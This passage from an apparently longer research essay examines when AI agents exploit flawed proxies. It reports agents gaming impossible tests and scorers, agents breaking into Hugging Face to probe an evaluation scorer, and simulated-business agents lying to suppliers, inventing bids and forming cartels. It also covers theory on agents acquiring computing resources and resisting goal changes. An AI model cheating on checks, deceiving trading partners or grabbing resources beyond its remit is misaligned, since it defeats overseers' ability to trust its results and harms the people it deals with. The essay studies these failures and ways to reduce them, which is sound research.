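The differences between models were much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. Every model faced the same impossible tests, so the constraint alone cannot explain who cheated. The instructions also mattered. Agents were told that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, which they could read as permission to cheat. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 episodes.

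Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that difficulty leads them to exploit proxies. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a signal in a network's internal activity that tracks whether a task is going badly. The signal rose during runs in which models went on to cheat, including some on tasks that had honest solutions, although one of those comparisons had only five cheating runs. *Breaking Bad* interprets the signal as pressure that makes cheating more likely but does not trigger it at a fixed level.

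Agents may cheat most on tasks they can sometimes solve. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of twenty tasks. More models tended to try cheating on the tasks with the most variable scores, which the paper takes to be at the edge of the models' ability. The two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were among those with the least variable scores. Hägele and colleagues had earlier found that an agent's ordinary errors also vary most at this edge.

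### More attempts at a task that is too hard

Spare capacity and binding limits can also combine to make an agent exploit a proxy. Suppose an agent has plenty of computation but not enough skill, so its owner runs it repeatedly until an answer passes the tests. If the tests sometimes accept a wrong answer, enough attempts will produce one that passes, even if the agent never intended to cheat.

An agent might have a hundred programming tasks. On fifty of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The agent can't solve the other fifty, but each attempt still has a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. After ten attempts per task, the owner has about 49 correct programs and 6 wrong ones. After a hundred attempts per task, the owner still has about 49 correct programs but 33 wrong ones. If a wrong program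 costs as much as a correct one earns, the most profitable limit is six attempts per task.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern on two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and weaker models produced more false passes. They concluded that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

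In mathematics, a false positive is a solution that reaches the right final answer by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. The gap between automatic and human marking persisted at every number of samples tested, so extra computation did not remove the problem.

### Cheating in measurements of ability

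Exploitation also distorts the measurements researchers would use to decide whether an agent has spare capacity. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows.

If METR counts those attempts as failures, as it usually does, the model's 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

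The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Horizons would take more than thirteen months to grow that much at a doubling time of 89 days, the fastest trend in METR's January data. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR without data for several of its informative long tasks, which implies that every attempt it had on those tasks involved cheating. This fits the constraint hypothesis, but long tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat, and METR adds that the wording of its instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

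An agent can also put a lot of effort into the test itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

### Comparing the cost of honest work and exploitation

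The two hypotheses can be reconciled if an agent exploits its proxy when finding and carrying out the exploit takes less effort than solving the task as intended. Wang, Joshi and colleagues start from this premise in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). They trained models on mathematics and programming tasks with planted loopholes, then made the models answer after only part of their written reasoning. Models that had learned to use a loophole could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models that solved the tasks without one needed nearly all of it. But the loopholes in the study were all easy to use, so the results cannot show whether agents avoid loopholes that take more effort.

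Suppose the honest solution to a task takes 100 units of computation, finding and using an exploit takes 400, and each unit costs 0.1. The table shows what happens if computation becomes ten times cheaper, the honest solution becomes ten times harder, or both.

| Situation | Cost of honest solution | Cost of exploit | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task and price | 10 | 40 | Honest |
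| Cheaper computation | 1 | 4 | Honest |
| Harder task | 100 | 40 | Exploit |
| Cheaper computation and harder task | 10 | 4 | Exploit |

Cheaper computation divides the costs of both routes by the same number, so it never changes which route is cheaper. It can still change what an agent does by bringing a route within its budget. On the harder task, a budget of 20 covers neither route at the original price but covers both at the lower price, and the agent then takes the exploit. The sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues reported could come from thresholds of this kind.

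If tasks grow harder as fast as computation gets cheaper, but the exploit does not get harder too, the honest solution keeps costing 10 while the exploit gets cheaper every year. An employer who responds to falling prices by assigning harder work could then push an agent towards the exploit without giving it any spare capacity for the intended task. A flaw in a test suite may stay equally easy to use however long the program has to be, but a supplier's freight charges may be harder to hide in a larger order.

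A penalty for exploitation changes the comparison because it need not shrink with the price of computation. If the agent counts the risk of getting caught as a cost of 10, the exploit in the last row costs 14, and the honest solution is cheaper again. At the original price, the exploit is still cheaper on the harder task, costing 50 compared with 100 for the honest solution. Cheaper computation can therefore make honest work more attractive when the penalty is fixed.

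The same comparison applies to agents with spare capacity. When an agent has found nearly all the legitimate savings, the next one may take so much effort that an exploit is the easiest way to raise the score further. An agent that only has to reach a pass mark has no reason to look for an exploit once it has passed legitimately, so this problem arises mainly when the goal has no stopping point.

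### How well the comparison fits the evidence

In separate experiments, Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to solve a task honestly and how hard it was to exploit it. They gave five models text-based games with planted exploits, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code. To make the honest route harder, they reduced the guesses allowed in a word game from six to two, shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly, or raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven. Exploitation rose with this difficulty for most models and games.

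In the Tower of Hanoi, an honest solution takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. The planted bug let an agent put a larger disk on a smaller one, which reduces the minimum to 5 moves with three disks and 13 with seven. The exploit therefore saves 2 moves on the easier puzzle and 114 on the harder one.

In the other experiment, Roth and colleagues kept the word game the same and hid the answer file in six ways, each making it harder to find than the last. Three models used the file less as it became harder to find. The other two always used it when the instructions gave its location and never otherwise. When models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had already done the work of finding the file and used it once nearly always used it again.

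The comparison also explains a result in *ImpossibleBench* that seems to contradict the constraint hypothesis. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had been easier in the original benchmark. Difficulty could not make an honest pass less likely, because none of the impossible versions could be passed honestly. But the agent had to understand the code before it could cheat, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that this took longer on the harder tasks.

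Giving agents an easy alternative to cheating can also reduce it. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So for some models, the factory could reduce cheating by making it easy for the agent to report that it cannot meet a target.

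The amount of computation required cannot fully explain why agents exploit proxies. The Claude models in Ozer and Nti's study could have cheated with little computation and had no honest way to pass, yet they reported the conflict in 238 of 240 episodes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, used a great deal of computation to cheat. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they developed a universal cheat for their evaluation within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it. This could still have taken less computation than completing the remaining tasks honestly, but nobody has measured the two amounts.

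Training affects both how willing and how able a model is to exploit a task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploitation rose by between 32% and 170%. Before this training, some of the models could not make enough progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit them, so the comparison does not separate greater ability from greater willingness.

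More thinking by the same model had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. These mixed results fit the cost comparison if extra thinking sometimes reveals an exploit and sometimes an honest solution, but extra thinking might also lead a model to reconsider a shortcut it would otherwise have taken.

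### An experiment that would separate them

To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would have to vary an agent's computing budget and the difficulty of the honest task independently. Every task would need an honest solution, a planted exploit and an automatic record of which one the agent used. The score would also have to keep rising with better work, so that an agent with spare capacity could still have something to gain. The table shows where each hypothesis predicts exploitation.

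| Task and budget | Slack hypothesis | Constraint hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, small budget | Rare | Rare |
| Easy task, large budget | Common | Rare |
| Hard task, small budget | Rare | Common |
| Hard task, large budget | Common only once honest gains run out | Less common |

Comparing the difficulty of the exploit with that of the honest task adds a prediction that neither hypothesis makes alone. Hiding the exploit better should reduce exploitation even when the budget and the honest task stay the same. The experiment should therefore also vary the difficulty of the exploit.

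Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran part of this experiment, testing several levels of reasoning effort on both easy and hard programming problems. But each problem included an incorrect test, so no amount of effort could produce a correct solution that passed every test.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also varied both budget and difficulty, using models that search for answers with the help of a learned scorer. Beam search uses the scorer at every step to decide which partial solutions to continue. Compared with choosing the best of many finished answers, it worked better on harder questions and with small budgets, but worse on easier questions and with large budgets. One possible reason is that beam search exploits the scorer's mistakes when it has computation to spare, which would support the slack hypothesis. However, the comparison measures how well each method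 worked and doesn't count exploits.

None of these studies varies the computing budget, the difficulty of the honest task and the difficulty of the exploit together. Roth and colleagues' games could be a good starting point, because they already have five levels for the task and six for the exploit. Adding three computing budgets would make 90 combinations, or 2,700 games per model at 30 games each. Researchers would have to choose models that sometimes cheat, because a model that never cheats would give the same result in all 90 combinations.

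## When a goal gives a bounded agent a reason to stop

An agent has a use for spare capacity only if its goal gives it a reason to keep working. If the factory asks its agent for forty parts at no more than last year's price, the agent can finish the job and stop, even if cheaper computation would let it do more. If the factory asks for as much profit as possible, the agent always has more to do, so it can use the extra capacity.

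### The same price fall with two goals

In an invented example, one agent has to reach a fixed target that takes 50 units of computation. A second agent has an open-ended goal. It buys n units at a price of c each and earns

log n − c·n,

where log is the natural logarithm. One more unit adds about 1/n to its earnings and costs c, so it keeps buying until 1/n = c. It therefore buys 1/c units.

| Price of a unit | Fixed target: units | Fixed target: spending | Open-ended goal: units | Open-ended goal: spending |
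|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 1 |

The first agent buys the same 50 units at any price, as long as the target is worth the cost, so when the price falls a hundredfold, it spends a hundredth as much. The second agent spends as much as before and uses a hundred times the computation.

Some goals without a stopping point have a weaker effect. In the earlier model of price and difficulty, the agent could always get closer to a perfect result, but its reward could never exceed 1. When the price of computation fell a hundredfold, the agent bought only ten times as much. The faster the returns from extra computation shrink, the less an agent's use of it grows when the price falls.

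### Standards that rise when search is easy

A satisficing agent's target may change. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Cheaper computation makes options easier to find, so an agent that behaved this way would keep raising its target.

Simon also described an opposite adjustment, in which a person may consider fewer options when good ones are easy to find. He thought this adjustment mattered more in persistent searchers, who respond to failure by looking further instead of settling for less. Search that takes little computation could therefore lead an agent to raise its standards or consider fewer options, depending on its design.

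An agent can also rationally raise its standard when computation gets cheaper. Simon's example was a house seller who chooses a minimum price, accepts the day's best offer if it is above that price, and otherwise waits another day. He showed how to calculate the best minimum prices if the seller knows how likely each offer is.

Suppose the factory's agent is selling an old press. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10,000, and each costs $200 to obtain. The agent should hold out for at least $8,000. One more offer has a one-in-five chance of beating that price, by $1,000 on average, so its expected gain equals its $200 cost. If each offer costs only $2, the agent should hold out for at least $9,800. It then needs fifty offers on average instead of five, but it still takes the first one that is good enough.

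If the factory's owner had set the standard at $8,000, the agent would still stop after about five offers, and the factory would save money on the search. Some tasks also have no higher standard to adopt. Simon observed that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for another.

### Doubt about whether the target is met

Even with a fixed target, an agent can always try to become more certain that it has succeeded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about a machine that has to produce exactly one million paperclips. A careful reasoner is never completely sure that it counted correctly, so if the machine has no other goal, it has a reason to keep checking and to acquire resources for better checks.

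Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice as an example. An enchanted broom has to fill a cauldron. If a full cauldron is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the broom gains a little by adding more water as long as the cauldron might not be full. It loses nothing by flooding the workshop, because its score depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

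How long an agent keeps checking depends on what each check costs and how much doubt it removes. Suppose the factory's agent must have a hundred bearings in the storeroom by Friday, and success is worth $1,000. After one count there is a 10% chance that it has missed a shortage, and each further count cuts that chance to a tenth. The second count is then worth $90, the third $9, the fourth 90 cents, the fifth 9 cents and the sixth less than a cent. The agent therefore stops after three counts if each costs $1, or after five if each costs a cent.

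A hundredfold price fall therefore adds only two counts. An agent that treated checking as free would never stop. The example also assumes that each count keeps reducing the agent's doubt. If the label on a box is wrong and every count relies on it, the agent has to reduce its doubt some other way, perhaps by ordering another hundred bearings. In Soares's example too, the greater danger comes from what the broom does to make sure it succeeds, since an agent that only recounted its bearings forever would mostly waste electricity.

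### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficing agent may not remain one if it can rewrite itself. The satisficer in the paper aims only for its expected utility to reach a set level. If it values paperclips and its level is nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But a maximizer with the same utility function would have at least as much expected utility. If working out a detailed plan is hard and self-modification is easy, the agent can reach its level by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the planning until afterward.

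A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the ten and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the coin lands.

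Sally's reason disappears if a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, because she then gains nothing by waiting for it. Such a cap on utility also rules out some strange gambles. Under Armstrong's definition, a 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips is good enough, because the expected number is ten. With the cap, the gamble is almost worthless. Another commenter proposed giving the agent utility only for having nine or ten paperclips. That agent would lose utility by becoming a paperclip maximizer, since it would soon have too many.

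Armstrong replied that agents with capped or banded utility are already maximizers of a bounded quantity, and both sides largely agreed that they were arguing about words. But the definition matters in practice, because an agent that maximizes a capped quantity still gains from reducing its doubt, whereas Armstrong's satisficer accepts 90% certainty.

His satisficer has a different problem because its definition does not determine which of several good-enough plans it will choose. One such plan might be to build a maximizer and let it run. A designer could tell the agent to choose the plan that uses the least of its own resources. The agent would then avoid building a maximizer that kept running after the target was met, unless someone else supplied the computation.

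### How computing power becomes something to acquire

An open-ended goal can also give an agent a reason to loosen its own computing limit. In the invented example with log n − c·n, halving the original price of computation is worth 0.25 to the fixed-target agent and 0.69 to the open-ended one. After the price has fallen a hundredfold, halving it again is worth 0.0025 to the fixed-target agent and still 0.69 to the open-ended one. However low the price falls, the open-ended agent gains as much from halving it again, which it could do by getting control of more computers, for instance.

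Omohundro, whose ladder of agent designs starts from the resources an agent has, argued in 2008 that most highly capable agents would try to acquire more resources. He counted this among the "basic AI drives", along with staying in operation and keeping their current goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned his argument into a mathematical model.

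The model divides the world into separate regions. At each step the agent splits its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and the agent follows the feasible strategy with the highest utility.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action in one region that gives back the resources it uses and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. Their first two theorems concern an agent that does not care what happens in that region. The first is that if the agent has enough resources to pursue a cheap lunch alongside an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The second is that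 if those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

A third theorem covers regions the agent cares about a little. If the accounting department's computers would raise the purchasing agent's score from 8 to 10, and nothing that happens in accounting can change the score by more than 1, the agent will take the computers.

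If the agent can certainly reach its target with what it already has, extra resources cannot improve its result, so the second theorem doesn't apply and the agent has no need to take them. The first theorem still applies, so taking them is also optimal, but even a tiny drawback would make leaving them alone the better choice. The model leaves out uncertainty. If the agent were only 99% sure of success and the accounting computers would make it 99.9% sure, then by the same reasoning, it would take them.

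The model also assumes a stable goal, available resources and a long planning horizon. Only the final state counts, so it doesn't matter how long the agent takes to recover the resources it uses to gather more. The model further assumes that the agent can find the best strategy, which no real agent can do in a complicated world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model cannot predict when a bounded agent would start to gather resources this way. They claim only that a powerful agent that roughly maximizes its utility would probably do so if it worked out how.

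### When more resources are not worth the trouble

Gathering resources takes time, which an agent with a short job may not have. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of output a day and could spend ten days setting up extra computers that would double this. On a 15-day job, it would produce 10 units with the set-up and 15 without it. On a 30-day job, it would produce 40 instead of 30. The set-up increases total output only if the job lasts more than 20 days, so keeping each job shorter than that removes the agent's reason to add computers.

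Discounting has a similar effect, even if the job never ends. An agent that valued each day's output 7% less than the previous day's would not gain enough from the set-up to make up for ten days of lost work. But cheaper computation weakens both protections. If it cut the set-up from ten days to one, the set-up would be worthwhile on any job longer than two days or, on an endless job, at any discount rate below 50% a day.

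An agent whose goal may change also has less reason to save up resources, because they might end up being used for the new goal. But Omohundro's argument implies that the agent would then have a reason to prevent the change.

Taking resources can also work against an agent's goal. The accounting department might notice that its computers were slow and have the agent shut down. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade with people for as long as trade brings it more than force would. This is reassuring if the agent is a purchasing agent that depends on the factory for electricity, but much less so if it is far more powerful than people, which is the case that concerns them.

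A designer can also give the agent a goal that is best met by a moderate amount of something. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta favour goals modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature within a healthy range (*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*). Too much is then as harmful as too little, so the agent has less reason to go to extremes.

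*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. Such an agent could still produce extreme outcomes. For example, it could achieve an expected stock of 100 bearings by taking an even gamble between 0 and 200. A penalty for every bearing above or below 100 would rule out that gamble, but the agent could still use extra resources to make sure the stock stayed close to 100.

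### Agents that run simulated businesses

Some tests give language-model agents an open-ended goal and months of simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a vending machine business. It could research products, email suppliers, and check its stock and bank balance. A sub-agent stood in for a worker who filled the machine, collected the cash, and set the prices.

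Early models often could not pursue profit for that long. According to the abstract, which Pihlakas and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's context filled up.

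Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the testing company Andon Labs' harder version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The agents also have to consider the price of their thinking. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that their instructions include a charge of $100 per million output tokens, so 10,000 tokens of thought cost a dollar.

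In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), more reasoning did not reliably bring more profit. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". Claude Fable 5 performed about equally at every setting, and always worse than the older Opus 4.7.

Fable 5 did look for power over other businesses. It planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. In five runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, yet it finished behind both. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

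Better behaviour did not go with higher profits either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned than its predecessors but less successful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182, and invented supplier bids while doing so. One of its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

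The agents' job was to make money, so their pursuit of money is not evidence that Omohundro's drives arise from other goals. Fable 5's plan for its competitor is closer to what he predicted, because control over supplies was a means to later profit. But the plan involved market power rather than computing power, so it is little evidence of whether an agent would work to loosen its own computing limit. Fable 5's output also described its customers as part of a simulation, and the agent might treat real customers differently.

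An earlier Claude-based agent that ran a real shop had the opposite weakness. Anthropic reports that it lost money and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Larger businesses remain difficult for agents even in simulation. In *AutoVend* (2026), each agent ran 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse, and four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules. Small mistakes can compound over runs this long.

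Agents can also have trouble stopping when their target is fixed. In *SimulCost* (2026), models chose settings for physics simulations that had to meet a standard of accuracy. Experts who read the logs found that models sometimes met the standard early but kept looking for the best possible settings, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the computation used. In other cases, models stopped too soon, despite signs that something was wrong with their results. A fixed target saves computation only if the agent recognizes that it has reached the target and treats that as a reason to stop.

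### Maximization, repetition and breakdown

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue goals whose target is a middle value. They ran ten trials of 100 steps on each test with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models now well behind the best. In one test, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets while random changes pushed them up and down. At every step it received the current levels and a reward, which was lower when a quantity was too high or too low.

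Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to control. With two, they often did well at first and then pushed one far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise to 301 above target by step 30. It should have added nothing more, but it added 15, then 20, then 25. Its additions kept growing, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at step 99 and the quantity was nearly 11,000 too high.

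Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures to a runaway maximizer and suggest that models may fall back on unbounded maximization when confused. They also suggest that a model may simply continue the pattern of its own recent actions. This second explanation seems to fit this trial better, because a maximizer of the stated reward would have added nothing, and an agent maximizing the second quantity would have had no reason to raise its additions by five at a time. The model had not broken down completely, since when the first quantity fell 6 below target at step 99, it added exactly 6 to that quantity at the next step.

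In another test, the model divided ten units per step between two goods, both with diminishing returns. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split but put everything into the first good from step 11, ending with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Any split would have given the same total of 1,230 units, so the model gained nothing by neglecting the second good. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably but did not prevent every such failure.

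Researchers could separate maximization from repetition by restarting the model at the current levels without the record of its earlier actions. A model that had been repeating those actions should stop adding to a quantity that is already too high, while a model that was maximizing the quantity should continue. They could also change which action raises the score. A maximizer would switch to the new action, a repeating model would keep to the old one, and a model that had broken down might do neither. Comparing separate runs would be less informative, because Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more over long sequences of actions anyway.

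By this standard, Fable 5's tactics look more like maximization than GPT-4o mini's additions do, because Fable 5 adapted them to each supplier or competitor. The difference would also affect what the factory should do if its agent ordered 11,000 surplus bearings. If the agent had been copying its earlier orders, restarting it with a clean record could solve the problem. If it had been trying to own as many bearings as possible, it would start ordering again after the restart, and cheaper computation would help it find more suppliers.
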